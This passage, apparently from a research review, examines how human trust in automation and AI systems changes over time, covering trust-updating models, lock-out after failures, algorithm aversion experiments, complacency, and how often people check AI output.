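For most participants *w*f was larger than *w*ₛ. Guo and Yang report that most people's trust varied at the start and then stabilised. They acknowledge that their model assumes that reliability is constant and that each result is immediately known to be a success or a failure. The assumption of constant reliability matters most, because after a person has seen hundreds of results, the trust the model predicts hardly moves, even if the system has changed.

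### The switched linear model

Williams and colleagues took another approach in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025). They kept a linear rule but gave it different coefficients for good and bad performance:

next trust = *A* × current trust + *B* × performance + *G*

Performance is positive when robots have recently found survivors faster than a long-run benchmark, and negative when they have been slower. The coefficients *A*, *B* and *G* have one set of values when performance is positive and another when it is negative. Four other sets apply when trust is very close to 0 or 100 percent, to keep it within that range.

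If performance stays constant and *A* is below 1, trust settles at (*B* × performance + *G*) / (1 − *A*). Williams and colleagues required only that the absolute value of *A* be at most 1, which prevents runaway growth but does not guarantee that trust settles. When they fitted one model to all 51 participants, *A* was 1.00 to two decimal places for both good and bad performance. Trust in that model has no detectable tendency to move towards a particular level, and past gains and losses add up.

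Part of the reason may be the way they recorded trust. Participants pressed a button to raise or lower it by 5 points, so the recorded value stayed the same at most time steps, and predicting no change was very accurate. It is hard to tell from such data whether trust returns very slowly or not at all.

Williams and colleagues also grouped people by their values of *A*. About 59 percent were "ambivalent", with similar values for good and bad performance. Another 33 percent were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8 percent were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. These labels call for some caution because *B* is negative in the pessimistic group's model, which, taken literally, means that better performance lowered their trust.

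The models for the three groups had lower maximum errors on new data than the single model for everyone. Two of them also did better than models fitted to each individual, which Williams and colleagues attribute to the individual models overfitting to chance features of the first session. However, the comparison uses only the worst errors, and a group of about four optimists is less likely than the full sample to include a very unpredictable person.

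| Family | Where trust settles | Main assumption | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order linear | At a level set by the inputs, if the weight on previous trust is below 1 in size | The same coefficients apply to good and bad news | 0.101 (Lee and Moray's model) and 0.139 (OPTIMo) in Guo and Yang's test |
| Beta distribution | At *T*\*, with ever smaller steps | Reliability never changes | 0.072 in the same test |
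| Switched linear | At a level set by performance, if *A* is below 1; nowhere in particular if *A* is 1 | One rule for good performance and another for bad | Maximum squared error for each group, not comparable with the others |

### Do old results count as much as new ones?

The models differ on whether the order of events matters. Suppose trust starts at 0.69 and ten uses bring nine successes and one failure. With the illustrative steps of 0.05 and 0.20, the simple rule puts trust at 0.72 after the tenth use if the failure comes first, and at 0.64 if it comes last. In the Beta model, both orders end at the same level because only the totals of successes and failures matter. An early failure causes a bigger immediate drop than a late one, but later successes make up the difference.

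Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, tested this with data from three experiments and 240 students. The students classified ships with an automated aid, saw the right answer each time, and then estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. Unlike most trust ratings, these estimates are on the same scale as reliability.

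A Beta model with equal weights did badly. Among participants with a clear winning model, it won for 0 to 9 percent in each of the eight conditions, and for only 4 percent even when the aid's reliability stayed at 75 percent throughout. It failed because the latest result strongly affected people's estimates however much experience they had.

The best model overall was a linear rule with two running estimates, one slow and one fast. In this model, people answer from the slow estimate unless the fast one has moved far enough from it to suggest that the aid has changed. The slow estimate moved by 1 to 4 percent of each error, and the fast one by 31 to 44 percent in six of the eight conditions. Both were needed, the fast one to explain the jump after each failure and the slow one to explain how people kept track of long-run reliability. Some people showed no sign of learning. In one condition,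 a model with a fixed estimate fit best for 47 percent of people.

Strickland and colleagues and Guo and Yang reach opposite conclusions about the Beta model, which differences between their tests could explain. Guo and Yang allowed failures to weigh more than successes, corrected the model with new ratings, and compared it with only two rivals, neither of which had both a fast and a slow estimate. They also asked about trust, which may change less from one trial to the next than a forecast of the next answer. The Beta model describes well how trust becomes more stable with experience, but the evidence is against its assumption that people give old and new results equal weight.

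Other experiments show order effects but don't settle which model is right. In the driving study by Liu and colleagues, the first failure lowered trust the most, which fits a model where early events have the largest effect. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) paired 80 people with on-screen search agents that reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the targets they found. One group met all three kinds of agent within each block of 21 trials, and the other met one kind per block. A model that included the sequence of trials performed better for the group with the changing mix, and Dekarske and colleagues suggest that recent trials, rather than early ones, may have had extra weight.

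### When reliability changes

If reliability changes, the equilibrium moves and trust moves toward it. With the illustrative steps, trust gets almost all the way there within 50 uses, so earlier experience hardly affects where it ends up. Suppose one group's system improves from 50 to 100 percent reliability, 10 points at a time, with 50 uses at each level, while another group's system declines from 100 to 50 percent in the same way. At the end of the 90 percent block, average trust would be 0.69 in the improving group and 0.70 in the declining group.

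In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment with 98 people. Participants used an automated recommendation to help them judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The ratio was 51 to 49. They completed 300 trials, rating their trust every ten, and received no feedback on whether their answers or the aid's were right.

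In the worsening group, trust started high and declined after a delay, as a model with lag predicts. Trust also declined in the improving group. According to the researchers' lab, the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, it kept falling even after the aid became 100 percent reliable.

A lag can't explain that. Someone who learns slowly may lose trust for a while as a system improves, because their trust is still higher than its reliability. But the last block contained no failures, so if every success raises trust even slightly, trust would have risen. Either people did not notice the successes or something else was lowering their trust.

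The laboratory's explanation is that participants learned early that the aid was not worth considering, stopped assessing it and so never found out that it had improved. A second experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues is consistent with this. When the aid started at 70 percent and improved, trust rose and then levelled off. However, its participants joined later and were not randomly assigned between the two starting points.

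Two further experiments with the same colour task complicate the explanation. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people gave an answer before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change it. Trust did not change significantly in either group, but the groups diverged in how often they switched to the aid's answer. Switching tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse, though the trend within each group was weak and not statistically significant on its own.

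Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then gave 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still stayed flat in both groups, and it was higher throughout among those who had started with the reliable aid. By the last block, their aid was right half the time and the other group's was always right, yet they trusted theirs more. This suggests that missing feedback was not the only reason trust had failed to follow reliability.

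Trust in an improving aid declined in one of the three experiments, and it failed to rise from a 50 percent start in all three. These results are hard to reconcile with the ship task, where students' estimates followed the aid's reliability with a lag. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference. The students forecast the next result after every use, while the colour-task participants said every ten trials how far they agreed that they could trust the system. People may update a forecast without changing their general attitude, which would also explain why switching followed reliability better than trust did.

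### Why lag is not yet hysteresis

Two people with different histories can trust the same system differently for a long time, even while both are still adjusting their trust. Under the linear rule, the difference between them shrinks by the same fraction with every use. If trust moves by 3 percent of each error, the difference halves in about 23 uses. If it moves by 1 percent, halving takes about 69 uses, and about 60 percent of the original difference would remain after 50.

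To test for hysteresis, an experimenter would have to give two groups different histories, bring them to the same reliability, and keep it there for several times as long as the difference in their trust takes to halve. If the difference disappears, trust was only lagging, but a lasting difference could mean there is more than one stable level. One of the ship experiments used this kind of design. The aid started at 90 percent reliability for one group and 60 percent for the other, then stayed at 75 percent for both for 80 uses. A slow estimate that moves by 3 percent of each error would close about 91 percent of the gap in that time. Across the three experiments, people's estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but did not reach it.

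The colour experiments can't show where trust settles under constant reliability, because reliability changed every 50 trials and the two groups finished at opposite extremes. The flat lines in Holland and Neyedli's results could mean that each group's trust had settled at its own level or, equally, that trust was changing too slowly to detect in 300 trials.

When reliability is constant and the user sees every result, each of the rules under which trust settles has only one equilibrium, so none of them can produce hysteresis. A second equilibrium requires the graph of expected change in trust to bend and cross zero more than once. The graph can bend if a person's trust affects how often they use the system or check its output, and therefore which successes and failures they see.

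## Can one bad experience lock a person out of good automation?

A person who stops using a system often stops seeing its results too. Suppose a fault drives an operator back to manual control, and an engineer then repairs it. The operator sees no sign of the repair, so their trust stays low and they have little reason to try the system again. This loop could permanently keep trust lower than the system's reliability warrants, even in someone who would readily change their mind if they saw the evidence.

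### Gao and Lee's model

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, put the loop into equations. They started from decision field theory, in which a person's preference between two options builds up over time until it is strong enough to produce a choice. They adapted it to operators who choose repeatedly between automatic and manual control. The model goes through the same sequence at every step:

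1. **Belief about capability.** The operator has one belief about how capable the automation is and another about their own capability by hand. If the operator can see how an option is performing, their belief about it moves part of the way towards its true capability. If they can't, the belief drifts back towards what they thought at the start.
2. **Trust and self-confidence.** Trust moves part of the way towards the believed capability of the automation. Self-confidence moves towards believed manual capability in the same way.
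3. **Preference.** Preference for the automation is trust minus self-confidence.
4. **Choice.** An operator using the automation switches to manual control only when preference drops below −*h*. An operator in manual control switches back only when it rises above *h*. Between these two values, they continue with whatever they are already doing.

Random noise also moves trust and self-confidence a little at each step, to represent everything the model leaves out.

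The threshold *h* separates this model from the simpler idea that people go with whichever is higher, trust or self-confidence. Gao and Lee included it because operators in their data spent either almost all of a trial in automatic control or almost none of it. Without a threshold, the simulated operators kept switching back and forth.

Gao and Lee also distinguish two kinds of automation in their model. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they don't accept the information it provides, so Gao and Lee call it mode-independent. The automatic sorter on a photocopier is mode-dependent because people can see how well it works only when they use it. "Visible" and "hidden" quality are easier terms to remember.

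### An example with two stable states

Suppose the automation has a capability of 1.0, and the operator has a manual capability of 0.6, which they judge correctly. Before using the automation, the operator believes its capability is 0.7. The threshold *h* is 0.27, the value Gao and Lee used, and there is no noise. This example uses their equations but is not one of their simulations.

While the operator uses the automation, they see how good it is. Trust settles at 1.0 and preference at 0.4, so they carry on. Then a fault reduces the automation's capability to zero. If belief and trust each cover half of the remaining distance at every step, as in Gao and Lee's settings for the clearer of their two displays, preference falls to 0.15, −0.10 and −0.29 over three steps. The last value is below −0.27, so the operator takes manual control. At that moment an engineer repairs the fault, and preference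 changes like this:

| Steps after the repair | Preference if quality is visible | Preference if quality is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.31 (operator returns) | 0.09 |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The operator returns to automatic control after five steps if quality is visible, but never returns if it is hidden, because preference stops at 0.1. With hidden quality, an operator of the repaired machine therefore has two stable states, automatic control with trust of 1.0 and manual control with trust of 0.7, and which one they are in depends only on their history. This is hysteresis in the strong sense of the bath with the plug. The operator switched to manual control when trust fell below 0.33 and would switch back only if it rose above 0.87, but trust can't rise past 0.7 while the machine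 is idle.

The hidden column is calculated as if the operator's belief returned to 0.7 immediately, which is the fastest recovery the model allows. A slower recovery would delay the rise to 0.1 but wouldn't change where it stops. So the fault made this operator stop using the automation, but they stay away because of their lukewarm first impression, not because they remember the fault.

More generally, lock-out happens in the noise-free model when the initial belief about the automation exceeds manual capability by less than *h*. An operator who had expected 0.9 from the automation would return to it, and so would one whose manual capability was only 0.4. Operators who do the job well by hand and initially expect little from the automation are most at risk.

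The threshold can also keep people from switching between manual and automatic control when quality is visible. If the automation's true capability were 0.7, the operator would see that it was better than manual control by 0.1, but this advantage would be too small to change which one they used. Two operators could then use the same machine differently forever, even though both trusted it equally and correctly. When quality is hidden, their trust can differ as well.

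Noise makes lock-out less permanent. Gao and Lee set *h* at 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise added to preference at each step, so that standard deviation is about 0.14. In the example, a locked-out operator's preference would be above 0.27 about 15 percent of the time, so they would typically return to automatic control within about a dozen steps. This is a short time, since simulated operators can switch more than once in a four-minute trial. Noise would hardly ever make them leave automatic control again, because preference would have to fall by more than four standard deviations. For lock-out to last several hundred steps, the operator's initial belief would have to be about 0.4 instead of 0.7. Outside the model, the noise might be curiosity, a busy day or a colleague's recommendation.

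### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a later version of the simulated pasteurisation plant. Some heard continuous sounds that reflected the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Everyone did one run of trials in which faults grew in automatic control and another in which they grew in manual control, and the order varied between people. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials and compared how much of each trial real and simulated operators spent in automatic control. The model explained 74 to 79 percent of the variance in the four conditions.

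These percentages measure how well the model can describe the data, not how well it would predict new data, because Gao and Lee chose its settings partly by searching for values that fitted. They acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test. The model has six parameters, five of which can vary independently, and a flexible model can fit many patterns. They defend the number by saying that each parameter describes a specific psychological process, and they call for tests on a wider range of tasks.

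They also changed one parameter at a time to see how much the fit depended on it. In the condition where the full model explained 79 percent of the variance, it explained only 6 percent without the threshold and 4 percent with the threshold raised to 0.7. Without inertia, so that trust followed belief immediately, it still explained 77 percent. In this experiment, people's reluctance to switch therefore mattered much more than how slowly their trust changed.

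The part of the model that produces lock-out was the most weakly tested. Every trial began in automatic control, so operators regularly saw how the automation was doing, and Gao and Lee treated only the quality of manual control as hidden. The speed at which an unobserved belief drifts back made almost no difference to the model's fit. Lock-out from hidden automation appears only in a separate simulation, where simulated operators kept using manual control after the automation had recovered because they couldn't see that it had.

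### Why trust recovered in some experiments

Early experiments had different results after automation recovered. In Lee and Moray's work with the pasteurisation plant, trust did not recover fully when the pump's automatic controller improved. In studies by Riley and by Parasuraman and colleagues, people went back to the automation without delay. Gao and Lee suggest that the type of automation may partly explain the difference. Someone who has switched off a pump controller can't see whether it has improved, whereas people in the other studies could have seen that the automation was working again.

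This explanation is plausible, but those experiments weren't designed to test it and differed in other ways. Systems are also hard to classify, because whether their quality is visible depends on the working routine as well as the machine. Gao and Lee use the pump as an example of hidden quality, yet they classed the automation in a very similar plant as visible because each trial started with it running.

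People can miss how good a system is even when its output is always displayed. Participants in Rittenberg and colleagues' colour task may have stopped assessing the aid's recommendations, as the researchers' laboratory suggests. If so, they were in the same loop as people who stop using a system, because without assessing the recommendations they could not learn whether the aid deserved more trust.

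Hidden quality doesn't fully explain who switches. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) describe operators whose manual control was failing. Very few switched to automatic control, and some continued by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain their reluctance. But operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. A high threshold for switching could explain why they persisted by hand, but not why they switched in one direction and rarely in the other. That requires something more, such as a low initial opinion of the automation. This preference for manual control isn't universal, since the operators in Gao and Lee's data leaned towards automatic control.

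### Learning traps

The same problem arises whenever people learn about an option only by choosing it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too. People avoid options that have gone badly, so they don't find out if they have underrated one. They do find out if they have overrated one, because they keep choosing it. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, treat this as one of several ways repeated choice can leave people with lasting biases.

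The effect can be large even when people react to each outcome reasonably. In a simple example, 1,000 people try a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, on a task they get right 70 percent of the time by themselves. Each person tracks the tool's success rate and quits as soon as it falls below 70 percent. After the first use, 200 people quit, followed by 160 after the second and 128 after the third, so 488 have abandoned a tool that is more accurate than they are. The average estimate of its reliability across all 1,000 people is 68 percent. It would have been 80 percent if everyone had seen all three results, whether or not they were still using the tool.

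The bias in this example arises entirely because some people stop using the tool and so never see how it performs afterwards. Nobody weighs a failure more heavily than a success. Negativity bias would make more people quit, while those who began with a good opinion of the tool would need to see more failures before quitting.

In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to people who keep using an option but choose it less often when they think it is inferior. They collect less evidence about the options they underrate, so they correct those mistakes more slowly. A user who keeps a distrusted tool for occasional jobs can therefore undervalue it for a long time.

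Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise choices and less reliable memory all weaken the effect. For the same reason, the noise in Gao and Lee's model leads locked-out operators to use the automation again. But these factors also make people persist longer with bad options, so operators who keep retrying an unreliable system experience more of its failures.

Theories of learning traps differ about what happens to a belief while nobody is testing it. In the counting example, people keep the low opinion they had when they gave up. In Meyer and Zwiebel's (2007) *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, a decision-maker's information becomes more precise with each acceptance and falls back to a baseline after each rejection. Gao and Lee's operator is closer to this second case. If people remember the failure, a designer has to address it to end the lock-out, perhaps by explaining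 what went wrong. If they instead fall back on a first impression, a better introduction to the system might have prevented the lock-out.

People may also avoid a system after a bad outcome without being trapped. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa weighs the hot stove effect against another explanation for avoidance, reliance on small samples. Someone who judges a system by its last few results may avoid it after a failure even if they can still see how it performs. They should come back when recent results improve, whereas someone in a trap never sees the improvement.

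### Aversion after a visible error

The best-known evidence that people abandon good automation after seeing it fail is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Before the paid task, some participants saw the results of 15 predictions by a statistical model, some saw the results of their own, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether to base their bonus for the next ten students on the model's predictions or their own.

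Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. The result held in three more studies. In two of these, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In the other, participants chose between the model and another person. Across all five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but as a group they were among the least likely to choose it.

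Confidence ratings suggest this happened because people lost confidence in the model over its small errors but largely excused their own bigger ones. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, average confidence in the model was 3.75 out of 5 among those who had seen no results and 3.34 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in human predictions was 2.92 among those who had seen no results and 2.78 among those who had seen their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

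Some loss of confidence was probably justified. The model's predictions for the students were wrong by about 23 percentile points on average, which may have been worse than participants expected. Their mistake was choosing the human, whose predictions were even less accurate. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so confidence in the model only had to fall to the same level as confidence in the human for most to reject the model.

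The studies don't show that people get locked out, because each participant made one binding choice, received no feedback on performance afterwards and could not go back to the model. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore measured how readily people leave a model, not how long they stay away. Because some similar earlier studies had produced weaker results, they repeated the airline study with a larger sample, and the repeat confirmed the effect.

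*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), a later paper by the same team, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Because people still see the forecasts they adjust, allowing adjustments could prevent both the initial refusal and the loss of information. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) traced avoidance of algorithms to the often wrong assumption that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Someone who believes this has no reason to check whether a system has improved.

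### Replies and failed replications

Some studies find little or no aversion to algorithms. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm and found no sign of aversion. Participants cared about returns, not whether a human or an algorithm produced them. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (−0.21 standard deviations). They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Their average covers resistance to AI in general, so it doesn't measure how people react to an error.

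People sometimes reject good advice for reasons other than distrust. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), about 45 percent of participants failed to follow correct algorithmic advice, both among the general public and at the US military academy. Some of them may have been confident in their first answer, according to the paper. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, had 288 people forecast share prices and found that practice at the task reduced reliance on an algorithm whether it was good or bad. The larger problem in their experiment was too much reliance on the bad algorithm, whose forecasts were off by about 18 percent on average. People would have done better to ignore it.

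Experiments that follow people for several rounds after an error test lock-out more directly. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) and Chacon and colleagues (2022) found, like Dietvorst and colleagues, that reliance fell more steeply after bad advice from an algorithm than after bad advice from a human. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) did not find this difference in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* Their 87 participants forecast water levels over ten rounds with advice from either an "algorithm" or an "expert". Both groups received the same advice, which was very bad in the first round and good in the rest.

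Leffrang and colleagues measured how far people moved from their own forecast towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Between the first and second rounds, the change was almost the same for the algorithm and the expert, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial difference. From the second round to the tenth, use of the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than use of the expert's, which is the opposite of a lock-out, although the difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

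A financial experiment, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), produced a similar pattern. After the adviser failed on day 7 of a simulated investment game, adoption of its advice fell to 54 percent when the adviser was an algorithm and 56 percent when it was a human. By day 10, adoption had risen to 65 percent for the algorithm and 58 percent for the human, a difference that could be due to chance.

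What people could see may partly explain why these results differ from those of the original studies. Leffrang and colleagues showed everyone the algorithm's forecast and the actual water level in every round, so even people who ignored the advice could see it improve. Gao and Lee's model predicts recovery under these conditions. A direct test would give people the same early failure, show the system's later results only to some of them, and leave everyone free to return to the system. Most of this research used advice in a fixed form, such as a number. A long conversation could reveal more about an adviser's competence or make a poor adviser more persuasive (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

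People who reject automated advice may keep rejecting it even when they can see how it would have performed. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a human opponent, and 88 of them received advice from an algorithm. Each player made a choice, saw the advice, and then kept the choice or switched. Afterwards they could work out how the other option would have done. Players rejected advice that contradicted their choice 71.9 percent of the time if they had just rejected such advice, compared with 26.0 percent if they had just accepted it.

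Part of this gap arises because some players reject advice more than others. But the pattern remained when Gill and colleagues compared each player's decisions with their own other decisions, though it was weaker after a rejection that led to a loss. The difference between the players who rejected advice most often and those who rejected it least also grew during the game. Early good advice made players more likely to accept later advice, and early bad advice made them more likely to reject it.

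However, the players had little evidence to learn from. Always following the algorithm would have raised their chance of winning a round from 30.8 to 35.2 percent. Over 50 rounds, they would have won about two more, a difference that is very hard to notice in a game that depends so much on luck.

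## How can trust debt grow while nothing seems to go wrong?

Under the hot stove effect, people can correct their view of an overrated option because they keep using it, but only if using it reveals its failures. A wrong figure in an AI-written report looks the same as a right one until someone checks it, and people may check less when they trust more. They then take the wrong figures they miss for correct ones, which raises their trust and makes them check even less.

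### Complacency and learned carelessness

Human factors researchers use the term *complacency* for insufficient monitoring or checking of automation. Reichenbach and colleagues give the example of pilots who rely on the autopilot so much that they neglect to monitor it. Complacency can lead to a *commission error*, in which a person follows wrong advice from the automation.

Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks to do and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, so it isn't necessarily laziness. Even people with nothing else to do find monitoring hard. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.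 The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

*Learned carelessness* may explain how complacency grows. Manzey and colleagues set out to test a similar process, a positive feedback loop. When an aid gives good advice, trust rises and the person puts less effort into cross-checking. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and the saved effort encourages the person to check even less next time. The more reliable the aid, the more often a skipped check has no consequences.

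They tested this with 88 engineering students and the diagnostic aid in AutoCAMS, the simulated space capsule. Everyone's session ended with a wrong diagnosis. Before that, the aid had given either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, and half of the participants had also seen it fail once at the very start. Tank levels, flow rates and other readings appeared only when a participant clicked on them, so the researchers could tell who had looked at the data needed to catch the error. These are the numbers of people who followed the final wrong diagnosis:

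| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Never saw the aid fail before | Saw one failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

No more people followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, and checking did not decline significantly during the longer session, which suggests that carelessness did not grow with each success. An early failure had a much clearer effect, cutting commission errors from 20.4 to 4.5 percent. In the longer session, it also raised the share of necessary readings that people checked from 92.0 to 97.4 percent. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from that failure, but checking stayed high even then.

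The experiment supports the idea that failures increase checking, but not that successes reduce it. Successes may take longer than a two-hour session to have that effect, and the researchers had warned all participants always to cross-check. The effort of checking also matters. In another experiment with AutoCAMS, Manzey and colleagues found that people kept up the easier checks but skipped parts of the more complex ones, especially when the aid could carry out the repair as well as diagnose the fault.

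People can also check a reading without noticing what it shows. Of the 11 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked about those readings, 4 of the 5 could not recall them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A supervisor who counted completed checks would have rated these people as careful.

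### When trust replaces checking

Some simple arithmetic shows how far the loop could go. Suppose a success raises trust by *a*(1 − *T*) and an observed failure lowers it by *bT*, as before. Now add two assumptions, chosen for illustration:

- The chance of noticing a failure is 1 − *T*, so a person with trust of 0.8 notices one failure in five.
- A failure that nobody notices raises trust as much as a success.

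The average effect of one use is then:

expected change = (1 − *T*) × [*pa* − (1 − *p*)(*b* − *a*)*T*]

Trust stops changing on average when the expression in square brackets is zero, which happens at:

*T*\* = *pa* / ((1 − *p*)(*b* − *a*))

If *T*\* is below 1, trust tends towards it. Otherwise the expression stays positive and trust climbs to 1, where checking stops. The switch comes at *p* = 1 − *a*/*b*. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.20, that is a reliability of 0.75:

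| Reliability | Settled trust if the user sees every failure | Settled trust if checking falls with trust | Gap between trust and reliability | Unnoticed errors per 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 | deficit of 0.17 | 17 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.50 | deficit of 0.10 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.78 | debt of 0.08 | 23 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | debt of 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 1 | debt of 0.10 | 10 |
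| 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 | debt of 0.01 | 1 |

(The last two columns describe the user whose checking falls with trust.)

At 90 percent reliability, a user who sees every failure ends up with a trust deficit of 0.21, while one who checks less as trust grows ends up with a trust debt of 0.10. Both react four times as strongly to failures as to successes, but this negativity bias doesn't protect people against failures they don't see.

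Making a system more reliable can let more errors go unnoticed. When reliability rises from 50 to 75 percent, errors per 100 uses fall from 50 to 25, but unnoticed errors rise from 17 to 25 because checking falls faster than errors do. Reliability has to exceed 83 percent before fewer errors go unnoticed than at 50 percent.

Above the switch, the user eventually cannot tell an 80 percent reliable system from a 99 percent reliable one, since both seem never to fail. They are also unlikely to notice if the system gets worse. Suppose trust has reached 0.99 and an update then cuts reliability to 50 percent. The user is checking one output in 100, and checks fewer still as trust keeps rising. Under these assumptions, they have about a 90 percent chance of never noticing a failure, although half of the outputs are wrong. Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. Bainbridge warns that an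 automatic controller can compensate for the fault, so operators see no trend until the process is beyond control.

Users can also reach full trust by luck below the switch. With a 70 percent reliable system, a user at the settled level of 0.78 has about a one in four chance of never noticing another failure, because each failure they miss makes them less likely to catch the next. With steps this large, every such user would eventually reach full trust. Trust would stay near 0.78 for long only if each success and failure changed it much less.

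### What if people never stop checking?

These results depend heavily on the assumption that users stop checking entirely at full trust. If the chance of noticing a failure follows 1 − *T* but never drops below one in five, trust in a 90 percent reliable system settles at 0.92, a debt of only 0.02. With a minimum of one in four, it settles at 0.91. Trust settles this close to the system's reliability partly by accident, because the failures users miss happen to offset their negativity bias.

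A minimum like this is realistic for many jobs, because some errors come to light without any checking, such as when a customer complains or a program crashes. The loop is most dangerous where errors have no visible effect for a long time, or where they affect someone else and the user never hears about it.

A sudden change in checking has a different effect. Suppose a user checks everything until trust passes 0.9 and then checks nothing. Trust in a 90 percent reliable system now has two stable levels, 0.69 and 1. A lucky run can raise a user's trust from 0.69 to above 0.9, after which they stop checking and their trust climbs to 1. It then stays there unless a failure is obvious without checking. This hysteresis leaves the person stuck in use, whereas the lock-out in Gao and Lee's model leaves them stuck in disuse.

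By contrast, counting a missed failure as a success makes little difference. If a missed failure leaves trust unchanged instead, the switch moves only from 0.75 to 0.80.

### How much do people check AI output?

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked output, for example against other online sources.

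*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users about trust and checking. About 67 percent agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Across all the users, answers about double-checking had no detectable relation to trust in the chatbot (a correlation of 0.01). If people who trusted more always checked less, as in the rule 1 − *T*, the correlation would be strongly negative. Pyae suggests that checking is a routine that can coexist with trust.

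This is evidence against the rule, but it isn't decisive. The study measured each attitude with a single question, and most participants were students, many of them in computing or engineering. Removing five people who gave the same answer to every question changed the correlation to −0.12, which was still not statistically significant. More importantly, the rule describes how one person's checking changes as their trust changes. A comparison between people can miss this if, for instance, careful people check a lot however much they trust the chatbot.

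Studies that observe or test people give less reason for confidence. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied beginners who used ChatGPT to make charts. The charts had 2.4 design flaws on average, but the study found only three attempts to verify the data, and participants tended to react only after something appeared to go wrong. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who tried an AI system for literature reviews gave a high rating for how much they trusted its summaries without additional checking. They had used the system only briefly, and it had required them to stop and confirm its work.

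High trust after so little use suggests that a debt doesn't always build up from a run of successes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports stronger evidence for this. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time. The questions were hard. Each had two options, and students in a preliminary test got only 47 percent right.

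When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 percent, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when there was evidence of errors. In terms of the illustration, these participants started with high trust, and the lack of feedback kept it high.

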